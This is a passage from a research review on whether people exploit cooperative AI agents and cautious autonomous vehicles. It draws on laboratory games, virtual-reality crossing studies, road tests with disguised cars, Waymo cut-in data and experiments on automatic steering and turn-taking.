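Overall, people cooperated with human partners 50.7% of the time and with AI partners 47.8% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. But they defected for different reasons. Among those who defected against a human, 29.9% had expected their partner to cooperate, compared with 41.1% of those who defected against an AI.

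Exploitation rose from about 15% of all choices with humans to 21% with AIs, while defection by people who expected their partner to defect fell from about 35% to 31%. People were less wary of the AI and more willing to take advantage of it. These two changes largely cancelled out, so a study that recorded only whether people cooperated would have found almost no difference between human and AI partners.

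The gender labels made a larger difference to overall cooperation than the AI label did. People cooperated with "female" partners 62% of the time when the partner was human and 55% when it was an AI. With "male" partners, they cooperated 39% of the time with humans and 40% with AIs. People who defected against a "male" partner mostly expected him to defect, while exploitation was most common against "female" AIs.

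Bazazi and colleagues suggest that the gender labels may have made the AIs seem more human, which would explain why overall cooperation hardly fell. They did not include an AI without a gender label, so they couldn't test this. If they are right, designers who give a machine human traits to win more cooperation may also expose it to the prejudices people have about one another.

### Does it help if a person gets the machine's money?

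Exploiting a machine deprives nobody of money if nobody receives its earnings. In most experiments, participants have to guess whether anybody does. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of 160 earlier studies and found that 132 did not mention what happened to the machine's money.

They then ran an experiment with 1,198 people in the United States. Participants divided money between themselves and a partner, sometimes after the partner had done something kind or unkind. The researchers varied who would receive the partner's share:

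| Who received the partner's share | How often people chose the less selfish option |
|---|---|
| A human partner | 29.9% |
| An uninvolved person, with a machine as partner | 24.3% |
| The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Participants had no information | 14.5% |
| The machine | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 9.4% |

People cooperated less with a machine whose money went to nobody than with a human partner. Giving the machine's money to an uninvolved person closed nearly three-quarters of that gap, but the remaining difference was statistically significant. People also reciprocated kindness from a machine only if a person received its money.

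When people had no information about where the money went, they tended to believe what suited them. Among these players, 42% thought that nobody received it, compared with 18% of people who read the same instructions but did not play. A driver who cuts off a robotaxi could similarly tell themselves that it is probably empty.

Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) found that people exploited an artificial agent even though it acted on behalf of a human. In their laboratory experiment, reported in the Universitat Jaume I working paper *Exploiting the machine*, people played prisoner's dilemmas against other people or against the agent. In one-off games, they cooperated equally often with both. In games with a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated less with the agent, and they were more likely to defect when they expected it to cooperate.

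These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Von Schenk and colleagues compared machines with and without a human beneficiary, so they could measure how much a beneficiary increases cooperation. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues compared a human with an agent that always had a beneficiary, so they could measure the remaining gap in cooperation but not how much larger it would have been without the beneficiary. Both sets of results fit the view that a human beneficiary restores some but not all cooperation.

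The remaining gap still appeared in different settings. Von Schenk and colleagues found it in choices without feedback between rounds, which are close to one-off games. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found it only when the same players met repeatedly. Repetition may matter because it lets people learn how much the agent will tolerate, while someone who is only dividing money has nothing of that kind to learn. An experiment could test this by varying the beneficiary within a repeated game.

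Cooperation may also depend on whether the beneficiary is a person or an organisation. In the 2021 experiments, some participants learned that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and they still exploited it in the trust game. When a robotaxi is carrying a passenger, other drivers can see a person who benefits if they cooperate. Delaying an empty one mainly costs a company money, though someone may be waiting for it.

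When a machine cooperates on a person's behalf, that person can receive little of the resulting gain. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), a language model made some participants' decisions for them. It always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, which raised average earnings, but most of the gain went to the other player.

### A group in which the AI label made no difference

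In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) expected people to cooperate less in a group that included an AI. They tested this with 236 people in a public goods game like the one described earlier. Each group had three people and one computer-controlled player, which the researchers presented as either a human or an AI. Everyone received 100 tokens per round for ten rounds. The pool grew by half, and the four players shared it equally.

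Contributions began at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40, whichever label the fourth player had. People gave an estimated 0.4 tokens less with an AI in the group, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. They chose the 5-token margin themselves and had not registered the test in advance. The amounts that the player and the rest of the group had given in the previous round did predict contributions.

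This is good evidence that an AI's presence doesn't by itself undermine cooperation in a group. It is weaker evidence that people don't exploit AIs, because players had no way to exploit only the AI. Each token in the pool returned 0.375 tokens to every player, so someone who kept a token gained 0.625, while the other two people and the AI each lost 0.375.

Players also saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the computer-controlled player had done. It gave everything in some groups, matched the average in others and gave nothing in the rest, but these differences had no clear effect on people's contributions. If people did not react to a player that never contributed, it is not surprising that they did not react to its label.

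Mutzner and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and suggest that having a human majority may have helped too. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), people who believed that all their partners were machines did cooperate less. Letting players punish one another raised cooperation but did not close the gap, while letting them both reward and punish closed it.

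Traffic resembles both kinds of experiment. A driver who blocks an AV in a queue also delays the people behind it, just as a player who withholds tokens hurts the whole group. But when there is no other traffic at a junction, a driver can take advantage of an AV without inconveniencing anyone except perhaps its passengers.

### Does a machine that always cooperates invite exploitation?

The AI in the 2021 experiments was no more cooperative than a person. Autonomous vehicles may be more cooperative than people, so it matters how people respond to a machine that never defects.

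Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. The partners were either humans or language-model agents, and the players exchanged messages before each choice. Some agents always tried to help the person, some were selfish, and some, which the researchers called "fair", balanced the two interests while slightly favouring their own. The fair agents usually cooperated but sometimes broke a promise to do so.

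People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with humans, even though they knew they were playing against machines. They cooperated significantly less with agents that always cooperated, and least with selfish ones. Partners changed every round, but each person met only one type of agent, so people paired with the always-cooperating agents had ten rounds to learn that their partners never defected. Drivers could learn the same about a fleet of identical AVs without meeting the same car twice.

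The label still had some effect. People broke their promises to fair agents more often than their promises to humans. Overall cooperation was similar partly because people agreed to cooperate with fair agents more often.

The three types of agent also wrote different messages, so it is unclear how much their choices alone mattered. Other studies found that constant cooperation can work well. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60% to 80% of people cooperated with a partner who proposed cooperation and kept to it, whether human or AI. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025), a partner who always cooperated raised the odds that people would cooperate by a factor of 2.3 compared with a partner who chose at random, nearly as much as the factor of 2.5 for a partner playing tit-for-tat.

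So some people reciprocate steady cooperation and others take advantage of it. Wang and colleagues also saw this split in people's expectations. When they asked participants how often others had cooperated with the always-cooperative agents, the answers clustered at the two extremes.

### How far the games predict behaviour on the road

The games are a better guide to when people will take advantage of an AV than to how often. The largest gap, 41 points, appeared when people already knew their partner had cooperated. A pedestrian who sees an AV slowing down is in much the same position. Two drivers who reach a narrow stretch at the same moment are closer to the players in chicken, where the gap was 13 points and less certain. If this pattern holds in traffic, people will take advantage of AVs most when they can easily see that the AV is yielding.

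A real crash, however, is far worse than one in the laboratory version of chicken, where players who both went first merely earned nothing. If they had each lost 1,000 points instead, going first would have been the better choice only if the other player yielded more than 97% of the time, rather than 40%. The AI yielded only about 69% of the time. Fear of a crash should therefore prevent much of the exploitation seen in the games, except against cars that people are sure will stop. The experiments with human-like partners provide little evidence about that case.

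Most encounters in traffic are one-off, like these games, but people who recognise a fleet's cars are in something more like a repeated game. The Spanish experiment suggests that this could make exploitation more likely.

Drivers also have to consider traffic law, onlookers and their own passengers, none of which was present in the games. They act within seconds and largely out of habit, whereas Karpus and colleagues' participants had to pass a test on the rules before playing, and nearly half of those who signed up failed it. A driver who usually lets people in may do the same for an AV without thinking about whether a person is driving it.

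In LMU Munich's *Philosophy* news release, Karpus says, based on the comparison with Japan, that driverless taxis might take off in Tokyo long before they become normal in Berlin, London or New York. That prediction depends on the results carrying over to traffic, which his own paper leaves open, and on people's courtesy having a large influence on where the taxis spread. Regulation, cost and software quality also matter, and Waymo has already spread widely in the United States, where people exploited machines more than in Japan.

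## Do drivers and pedestrians take advantage of cautious vehicles?

Some people take advantage of cautious vehicles, but researchers have not shown that this is common on real roads. Game theory predicts a lot of it, and in virtual reality people step out far more often in front of a car they know will stop. In real traffic, drivers seem to leave a little less room when they pull in ahead of autonomous vehicles, though there may be innocent reasons for that.

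### Crossing "with impunity"

On most streets, pedestrians wait for cars even when they have the right of way, because a collision would hurt them much more than the driver, and any driver might be drunk or distracted. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) treats the encounter as a game of chicken and argues that pedestrians would have the advantage over AVs, which don't drink or look at phones and which follow the law. As long as the car has enough distance to brake, he writes, pedestrians "can cross with impunity". They would even have a reason to act unpredictably, because a step into the street may be enough to slow the car down. Cyclists could likewise ride in the middle of the lane.

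Passengers would find this frustrating. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares the ride to driving along a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a possible result, in which people keep driving themselves because pedestrians still hesitate in front of a human driver.

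Some of the crossing that Millard-Ball predicts would not be exploitation, because the pedestrians would only be using a right of way they already have.

Millard-Ball has in mind a city where most cars drive themselves, and his argument is weaker in a mixed population. A pedestrian who steps out in front of an AV may also be stepping out in front of a human driver in the next lane. She also has to recognise that the car is an AV.

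### How certain a pedestrian has to be

Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, illustrate the argument with these payoffs (the first number in each cell belongs to the AV):

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian walks |
|---|---|---|
| **AV yields** | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **AV drives on** | 1, −1 | −100, −1,000 |

Let *p* again be the probability that the other side yields, here the car, and let *K* be the cost to the pedestrian of being hit, here 1,000. Waiting is worth −1 whatever the car does. Walking is worth 1 if the car stops and −*K* if it doesn't. Walking is therefore better when

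*p* − *K*(1 − *p*) > −1, that is, when *p* > (*K* − 1)/(*K* + 1).

With *K* = 1,000, the threshold is 999/1,001, or 99.8%. Compared with waiting, a pedestrian who walks gains 2 if the car stops and loses 999 if it doesn't, so walking is better only if fewer than about 1 car in 500 would fail to stop.

A penalty of 1,000 is very low for being run over. If walking at once saves 10 seconds, the 2 units gained are worth 10 seconds and the 999 units lost are worth only about 83 minutes. Someone who thought being hit was as bad as losing ten years would walk only if the chance of the car failing to stop were below about 1 in 30 million. No pedestrian can judge a car's reliability that precisely. People probably look at whether the car has room to stop or is already slowing down, and then treat the remaining risk as zero.

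Şahin and colleagues add that people consider whether they might be punished. Suppose the pedestrian risks a fine *F*, and the probability of getting it is *s*. If the car is certain to stop, walking is worth 1 − *sF* and waiting is still worth −1, so walking is the better choice only if *sF* is less than 2. The severity of a crash no longer affects the decision, but even a modest fine can. A 5% chance of a fine worth more than 40 units would make a purely self-interested pedestrian wait.

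### What people say they would do

Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, gave 998 drivers in China and South Korea an eleven-item questionnaire about bullying other vehicles. Overall, the drivers reported a stronger intention to bully AVs than to bully human drivers. Intentions to drive aggressively were stronger among Chinese than Korean participants, men than women, and younger than older people. Attitudes to AVs were only weakly related to the intention to bully them.

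*Moral disengagement mechanisms in interactions of human drivers with autonomous vehicles* (Paschalidis and Chen, 2022) notes in its review of earlier work that the scores were low overall. The survey therefore suggests that most drivers don't plan to bully anyone, but are somewhat less reluctant to bully a machine.

People may also judge such behaviour more leniently when the victim is an AV. Liu, Zhai and Li (2022), in *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, showed 956 people a video of a car that kept braking suddenly in front of another vehicle. Participants found the behaviour more acceptable and less immoral when asked about it "toward this AV" than when asked about it toward a human driver. When the question didn't draw attention to the victim, the judgements did not differ. Drivers who don't notice that a car is an AV, or don't think about it, may therefore treat it like any other car.

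Paschalidis and Chen suggest that drivers may suspend their usual moral standards around AVs, for example by telling themselves that nobody is harmed. In a 1975 experiment they cite, researchers blocked other drivers with a vehicle and sometimes hid its driver behind a curtain. Hiding the driver was linked to more aggression, and an empty robotaxi also has no visible driver.

However, these surveys are weak evidence of exploitation. People can say they would bully a car without doing it, and the driver in the video gains no space or time by braking repeatedly. A driver who does exploit an AV may feel no hostility towards it.

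### Stepping out in virtual reality

Şahin and colleagues also tested their argument with a game in which 36 people wore headsets and walked across a real room to deliver pizza on the other side of a virtual street. Two waves of cars went by, about three seconds apart. Participants could cross between the waves, in front of the oncoming cars, or wait until all the cars had passed.

The first car in the second wave was either an AV, which always stopped, or a human-driven car. Participants could ask a human driver to stop by making a gesture and pressing a button, and half of the drivers then stopped. The researchers had told participants that AVs would always yield and that human drivers might not.

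In one analysis, the researchers counted crossings in front of human-driven cars only if people set off before they could know whether the driver would stop. In another, they compared AVs with human-driven cars that posed no greater risk, because the driver would stop if asked. These are the estimated probabilities of crossing in front of the cars:

| | Human driver might not stop | Crash risk equal |
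|---|---|---|
| Human-driven car | 26% | 72% |
| AV | 73% | 71% |
| Participant alone | 38% | 81% |
| Police officer present | 16% | 36% |
| Mother and child waiting | 39% | 73% |
| Another pedestrian walking out | 74% | 100% |

People were nearly three times as likely to cross in front of an AV as in front of a human driver who might not stop, but the difference disappeared when the risk was equal. They seem to have crossed because the car would stop, and hardly cared whether a person was driving it. In the laboratory games, by contrast, people exploited machines more than humans even though they expected both to be equally cooperative.

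The equal-risk comparison can't rule out a modest difference between the two kinds of car, because it uses only 524 of the 860 trials and leaves out the people who took a risk with a human driver. One result suggests that automation itself may also matter. With the risk equal, a waiting mother and child made people 19 percentage points less likely to cross in front of human-driven cars, but had almost no effect when the car was an AV. Participants may have felt less obliged to set a good example in front of an AV. But Şahin and colleagues tested several such combinations, and one could easily stand out by chance.

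People didn't need much of a reward to cross in front of the cars. They earned one point for delivering the pizza and another for doing so in time. In urgent trials, they could get the second point only by crossing in front of the cars, and they did so 49% of the time. In the other trials, they could wait and still get both points, but they crossed in front of the cars 35% of the time, apparently to save a few seconds.

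The police officer had a large effect, partly because the game penalized breaking the norm. The officer caught people in half of the trials, and anyone caught got no points. Crossing in front of an AV therefore earned 1 point on average. That was no more than waiting earned in urgent trials, and in other trials waiting earned 2 points. The effect of the other pedestrian is harder to interpret, because that pedestrian stopped the traffic and participants could follow.

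The experiment shows how people behave once they know that AVs always stop, but it doesn't show that they would work this out for themselves. Şahin and colleagues mention a virtual-reality study of 180 people in which pedestrians waited longer before crossing when the traffic included AVs. They suggest that the results differ because their own participants knew in advance how the AVs would behave.

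Drivers in simulators also take smaller gaps in front of AVs, at least in some conditions. Paschalidis and Chen cite a 2017 study by the British research organisation TRL in which drivers accepted smaller gaps when AVs made up more of the traffic. Some said they did so because an AV would react faster and had been programmed to avoid crashes.

### Two road tests with a disguised car

Researchers have also tested drivers' reactions on real roads by making an ordinary car look self-driving. A Dutch team found that drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of it, but an American team found no significant increase in dangerous behaviour.

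#### The Dutch test

For *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022), Soni, Reddy and colleagues recruited 18 men to drive their own cars on a quiet, straight road near Rozenburg. The same professional drove the test car in every run and kept to the same speeds. In some runs, the test car had a fake laser scanner on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side, and the driver held the wheel low down.

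In each run, the participant waited in a car park while the test car approached at 40 km/h, and lowered their hand at the last moment when they would still have pulled out in front of it. For safety reasons, participants didn't pull out. They indicated significantly smaller gaps for the supposed AV.

Participants then followed and overtook the test car. They followed the supposed AV no more closely than the ordinary car and left it as much room at the side, but they cut back in closer to it after overtaking. The average gap at that point was 1.7 seconds, and it was 1.3 seconds among participants who had read that the AV avoided risks and drove very safely.

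Both differences appeared where the participant would be in front of the AV and the AV would have to keep its distance. When the participant was behind or beside the AV and responsible for the distance, the label made no clear difference. Exploitation would produce this pattern, because drivers would demand more of the AV only where it had to brake. Confidence in the AV would also produce it, because a driver who believes that AVs brake reliably may think a smaller gap is just as safe, without wanting to take advantage of the car.

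What participants read about the AV also seemed to affect their gaps at the car park. Among those who read the favourable description, the average gap fell from 8.8 seconds to 7.6, or by about 14 metres at 40 km/h. Among those who read that the AV might miss things in its surroundings, it fell only from 6.7 seconds to 6.5. However, participants always read the descriptions before their last three encounters with the supposed AV, so practice may explain part of the reduction. The two groups were also small, and their average gaps differed from the start.

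#### The American test

*Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, published by NHTSA in June 2026) describes an experiment on drivers who didn't know they were in one. In 2019, the researchers drove a Cadillac around a loop of Maryland freeways 48 times. On 32 trips, it had large "self-driving" markings, a pod on the roof and an illuminated sign that read "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". On the other 16, it looked like an ordinary car. A person sat behind the wheel on every trip and used a driver-assistance system on half of them.

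Sensors measured how close other vehicles came. The researchers counted a cut-in when a vehicle entered the Cadillac's lane less than 0.6 seconds ahead of it, and tailgating when a vehicle stayed less than 1 second behind it for at least 20 seconds. An observer in the back seat watched the drivers who passed.

| What other drivers did | Ordinary appearance | "Self-driving" appearance |
|---|---|---|
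| Looked at the car for more than 2 seconds while passing | 2.9% | 29.6% |
| Moved to a lane further away while passing | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Cut in, as a share of vehicles entering the lane ahead | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Tailgated, as a share of following vehicles | 11.1% | 12.2% |

The differences in long looks and moving away were statistically significant, while those in cut-ins and tailgating were not. Drivers also took longer to pass the marked car, about 5.5 to 6 seconds on average instead of 4.5. Drivers behind it tailgated less when the sign said automation was on (10.2%) than when it said automation was off (14.1%). If anything, people seem to have been wary of the car.

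The cut-in figures don't rule out some exploitation. The difference between the marked and ordinary cars was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +5. At the top of that range, the marked car would have had nearly 50% more cut-ins than the ordinary one. But other drivers didn't seem to seek out the space in front of the marked car, since about 27 vehicles per trip moved in ahead of the car whether or not it was marked.

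#### Why the results differ

The Dutch drivers knew much more about the car than the Maryland drivers did. They had seen pictures of the supposed AV beforehand and encountered it six times. Most of the Maryland drivers had probably never seen an AV, and they had only a few seconds to look at this one. Many of them stared at it, and some moved away. Drivers have good reason to give a car more room when they don't know what it will do.

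The setting matters too. A driver waiting to leave a car park gets out sooner by accepting a smaller gap. The Cadillac mostly drove in the rightmost lane, at or slightly above the speed limit, and other drivers had little to gain by squeezing in ahead of it.

The Dutch drivers also took no risk by lowering a hand, whereas cutting in on a freeway can cause a crash. All 18 Dutch drivers were men, most worked in science, technology or engineering, and they knew their reactions were being studied. The Maryland study had a much larger and more ordinary sample, but it covered only freeways.

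Averages may also hide drivers' opposite reactions. Soni and colleagues cite a Chinese field experiment with ten drivers in which those who believed in AVs followed an AV more closely than a human-driven car, while sceptics kept further back. If the Maryland drivers were similarly divided, the label would have had little effect on average.

The most important of these differences is probably whether drivers know how the car behaves. In both tests, the car did nothing to show other drivers that it was more accommodating than a human driver, so they could judge it only by its appearance. In a driving-simulator study, *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026), people responded significantly differently to AVs that yielded, AVs that didn't yield and AVs that responded to the human driver. A label may therefore matter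 less than what people have seen such cars do. If so, the Maryland result is weak evidence of how drivers behave in a city where they meet robotaxis every day.

### People who block or tease AVs

People sometimes obstruct AVs on purpose. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020) describes ten such incidents, ranging from playful to aggressive, observed over four years in five studies across three countries. The cars carried fake sensors and the words "Driverless Vehicle", and the driver hid inside a costume that looked like a car seat. The researchers call the obstruction "griefing", a term from online gaming for harassing other players.

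Such incidents may not be very frequent. Paschalidis and Chen cite a video analysis of encounters between AVs and other road users that found only a few cases of people "testing" the vehicle, about one every five hours. At that rate, a fleet of a hundred vehicles driving ten hours a day would still meet about 200 such people daily, which could be a nuisance. But the rate may fall once the vehicles are no longer a novelty.

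Many people who obstruct these cars may only be curious to see what the car will do, so obstruction doesn't prove exploitation. Curiosity can fade after people have seen the car stop a few times, but the wish to cross the street sooner will not. Researchers who count blocked cars therefore need to separate people who wanted to get somewhere from those who wanted a reaction.

Pedestrians also step out in front of human drivers, and drivers cut one another off, so a video of someone doing either to an AV can't show that it happens to AVs more often.

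### Crashes from behind

Other vehicles used to hit AVs from behind unusually often. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) compared Californian AV crash reports from October 2014 to March 2020 with a large American study that recorded people's everyday driving. Both sources included minor crashes.

| Vehicles | Times hit from behind per million miles |
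|---|---|
| All AVs under test | 17.2 |
| Cruise, mostly in downtown San Francisco | 43.6 |
| Waymo, mostly in suburban Mountain View | 10.4 |
| Human drivers, all roads | 3.6 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 7.6 |
| Human drivers, dense urban areas | 6.6 |

AVs were hit from behind at almost five times the rate of human drivers overall, but companies tested them in places where any car is more likely to be hit this way. Waymo's rate did not differ significantly from that of human drivers in business and industrial areas. The figure for human drivers in dense urban areas is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 16, and downtown San Francisco may be busier than most of the places that figure covers.

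The difference was clearest for cars that had already stopped. Other vehicles hit stopped AVs 8.9 times per million miles, compared with 1.8 times for stopped human-driven cars in business and industrial areas. For moving cars, the rates in similar surroundings did not differ significantly. Goodall concludes that if the AVs' behaviour contributed, it was probably because they stopped when or where other drivers didn't expect, rather than because they braked too hard.

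This suggests surprise more than exploitation. A driver who runs into the back of a stationary car gains nothing and has usually misjudged what it would do. Someone who exploits an AV's caution is more likely to be in front of it, and may be gone by the time a third vehicle hits the AV from behind.

### Cutting in on real robotaxis

The most direct evidence comes from recordings that Waymo's cars made in ordinary traffic, which the company shares with researchers. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) found 706 cases of a driver moving into the lane ahead of a Waymo and 3,172 of a driver moving in ahead of another human driver nearby.

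| | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car moving in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median slowdown of the car behind | 2.42 km/h | 1.42 km/h |

The typical gap ahead of a Waymo was 2 metres shorter. The difference was nearly as large (7.51 metres compared with 9.25) when the researchers looked only at cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, so the higher speeds do not fully explain it. Alhuraish and colleagues think some drivers may be exploiting the AV's caution, while others may have learned that it brakes smoothly and feel safe with less room.

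The shortest gaps, however, were less common ahead of Waymos. They should have been more common if many drivers were taking as much advantage as they could. The way Waymos follow other cars could explain both results. A car that keeps a steady distance leaves gaps of similar size, so drivers would find fewer very short or very long ones. The researchers acknowledge that the Waymos' following distance may have affected the results.

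Cars that moved in ahead of a Waymo were going faster than it by a median of 6.9 km/h, compared with 3.8 km/h for cars that moved in ahead of human drivers. The researchers also treat this higher speed as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo to make room. But a car that is pulling away needs less space, so the smaller gaps may have demanded no more of the vehicle behind.

If this was exploitation, it had little effect on the Waymo, which slowed by about 1 km/h more than a human driver did. The recordings can't show whether the drivers knew that the car was a Waymo, or whether they would have left more room for a person. Waymo's researchers described the dataset in a 2021 paper, so the recordings probably predate the more assertive driving that Bindley reported.

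In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) studied 7,636 lane changes from the same dataset. They sorted vehicles into "cooperative" and "defective" groups according to how gently they drove. A larger share of AVs than of human-driven vehicles was cooperative, both when changing lanes and when another vehicle moved in ahead of them. Drivers may therefore have more opportunity to exploit AVs. But few of the lane changes had the payoffs of a chicken game, so Millard-Ball's model may suit crossings better than lane changes. Chung and colleagues present their work mainly as a method, because the dataset contains inaccuracies. These could also affect a comparison that depends on 2 metres.

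For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people in October and November 2025, including eight who had used robotaxis in Wuhan, China. Overcautious driving was one of the main complaints, partly because it let other vehicles cut the robotaxi off. These are passengers' impressions, and passengers who remember being cut off in a robotaxi may not remember how often it happens in an ordinary taxi.

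One rider in Guangzhou saw it as an advantage that a robotaxi shows no emotion when someone cuts in, whereas a human driver may start arguing or competing with them. This makes the ride calmer, but it also gives other drivers less reason to worry about an angry response if they cut in on a robotaxi.

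## Does automation weaken cooperation among people over time?

In laboratory experiments lasting a few minutes, automation can weaken cooperation among people, but the effect depends on what the machine takes over. In the main experiment on this question, automatic steering ended turn-taking between drivers, while automatic braking made them give way more often. In other experiments, people who programmed a car in advance cooperated more than people who made the same choice directly. Nobody has followed drivers for months or years to see whether courtesy on real roads declines.

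### Ten rounds on a single-lane road

Shirado and colleagues had 150 pairs of people play the chicken game. Each player drove a miniature robot car over the internet from home, watching through its camera. The two cars headed towards each other from opposite ends of a single-lane road. A driver could leave the road to let the other car past, but this cut their own speed by three-quarters.

Players could earn up to $1.50 a round. The amount fell by 5 cents a second and reached zero after 30 seconds, and a crash left both players with nothing. Each pair played ten rounds, so they had time to start taking turns.

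Some cars only gave a warning when they came close to an obstacle. Others also braked to a halt once, and the driver then had to decide what to do. A third group swerved off the road automatically at the last moment, and a fourth had both systems. In half of the pairs, the players could send each other two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" Both players in a pair had the same equipment and knew it.

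| Assistance | One side gave way (no messages) | Took turns (no messages) | Took turns (with messages) | Sent a message when they could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% | 42.3% |
| Braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Both | Similar to braking | 5.3% | 5.3% | 17.7% |

Without assistance or messages, both cars swerved in about half of the rounds, and they crashed in 10.7%. Being able to send messages greatly increased turn-taking, except among drivers with automatic steering. None of the 30 pairs with only automatic steering took turns.

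Braking significantly increased how often one side gave way, but its effect on turn-taking could be due to chance. Each turn-taking figure comes from only 15 pairs, so a few cooperative pairs could change it considerably.

Speed helps explain the difference between the two systems. A driver who gives way has to do so early enough for the other driver to notice and keep going. Drivers with automatic braking slowed down, which gave them time to work out who would go first. Drivers with automatic steering sped up, and even when one swerved early, the other often had too little time to benefit. Their messages often failed too, because the cars had already passed each other.

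Shirado and colleagues also classified how drivers weighed their own progress against the other driver's. Purely self-interested behaviour rose from 13.6% of the time under manual driving to 79.3% with automatic steering. This is weaker evidence of a change in people's values than it seems, because the researchers gave drivers no credit for helping when the machine swerved for them. Drivers with automatic steering left the swerve to the machine 88.3% of the time without messages and 71.0% with them. The rates of self-interested behaviour were almost the same, at 88.0% and 70.7%, so the two measures largely record the same thing.

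### Why automatic steering ended turn-taking

Automatic steering made it pay to go straight whatever the other driver did. With the standard numbers, a clear run is worth 10 and yielding costs 4. Suppose an automatic swerve costs only 3. If both drivers go straight, both cars swerve and each driver gets 7 instead of crashing:

| | B goes straight | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes straight** | 7, 7 | 10, 6 |
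| **A yields** | 6, 10 | 6, 6 |

A driver who goes straight gets 7 or 10, and one who yields always gets 6. But if both always go straight, they average 7, when they could have averaged 8 by taking turns.

Shirado and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection. The label doesn't fit if cooperating means yielding, because two drivers who both yield get 6 each, less than the 7 they get by both going straight. It does fit if cooperating means taking turns. These are the average payoffs over two rounds:

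| | B takes turns | B always goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes turns** | 8, 8 | 6.5, 8.5 |
| **A always goes straight** | 8.5, 6.5 | 7, 7 |

A driver who stops taking turns gains only 0.5 per round while the other driver continues, and loses 1 per round once the other stops too. Two people who expected to meet many times would therefore have good reason to keep taking turns.

Taking turns gives drivers a higher payoff than always going straight only if an automatic swerve lowers a driver's payoff by more than half as much as yielding does. If the swerve lowered it by 1, two drivers who always went straight would get 9 each, and taking turns would make both worse off. The experiment may have been closer to this case, because players with automatic steering earned more than players in any other condition, including those who had successfully taken turns.

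Among pairs with messages, automatic steering raised average earnings from 55.8 to 65.4 cents a round. Shirado and colleagues describe the difference as a 14.7% surcharge that manual drivers paid for the chance to reciprocate. However, the drivers did not choose to pay it, and much of the difference probably came from crashes. If manual drivers crashed in about a tenth of rounds, they earned about 62 cents on average in the other rounds, so avoiding crashes could account for up to about two-thirds of the difference.

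Players were more satisfied with a partner who gave way to them, regardless of how much they earned, and automatic steering did not significantly improve their satisfaction with their partners. In the talk *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*, Shirado (2025) sums up the pattern by saying that the assisted drivers coordinated successfully but the people themselves were not willing to coordinate.

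#### Are the payoffs the whole explanation?

The cars with both systems were meant to test this. Each car stopped once, and if the driver kept going towards the other car, it slowed by 75% and swerved. An automatic swerve therefore cost more than a manual one, and drivers could again earn the most by taking turns. These drivers gave way about as often as drivers with braking alone, but took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, even with messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that automatic steering also makes people stop seeing the encounter as a problem they share.

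The payoffs could still explain part of this result, because the combined system also made it less risky to go straight. Suppose its automatic swerve deducted 5 points, so that the payoff when both drivers went straight was 5. Going straight would then be the better choice if the other driver yielded more than 20% of the time, compared with 60% in a game where the payoff for a crash is 0. Drivers still had a reason to take turns, but failing to do so was much less risky.

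### What happened when the steering stopped helping

Shirado and colleagues ran another 30 pairs, all with messages, to see whether the effect would outlast the technology. In half of these pairs, automatic steering came on after the fifth round. Drivers quickly began to give way less, swerve later, drive faster and send fewer messages.

The other pairs started with automatic steering and lost it after the fifth round. They did not give way significantly more often than the researchers estimated they would have with it still on. Their speed and messages did not change significantly either, although the players knew they now had to steer for themselves.

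This shows that turn-taking may not return as soon as people need it again, but it is weak evidence of lasting damage to a norm. Five rounds take at most two and a half minutes of driving, and only 15 pairs lost automatic steering. These pairs had also never practised taking turns together, so they may have been slow to form a habit rather than to recover one. A stronger test would let pairs take turns first, then give them automatic steering, and then remove it.

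### Physical and virtual cars

Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, compared physical robot cars with virtual ones. The 240 players saw nearly the same view in both settings and knew which kind of car they were driving. These are the results without automatic steering:

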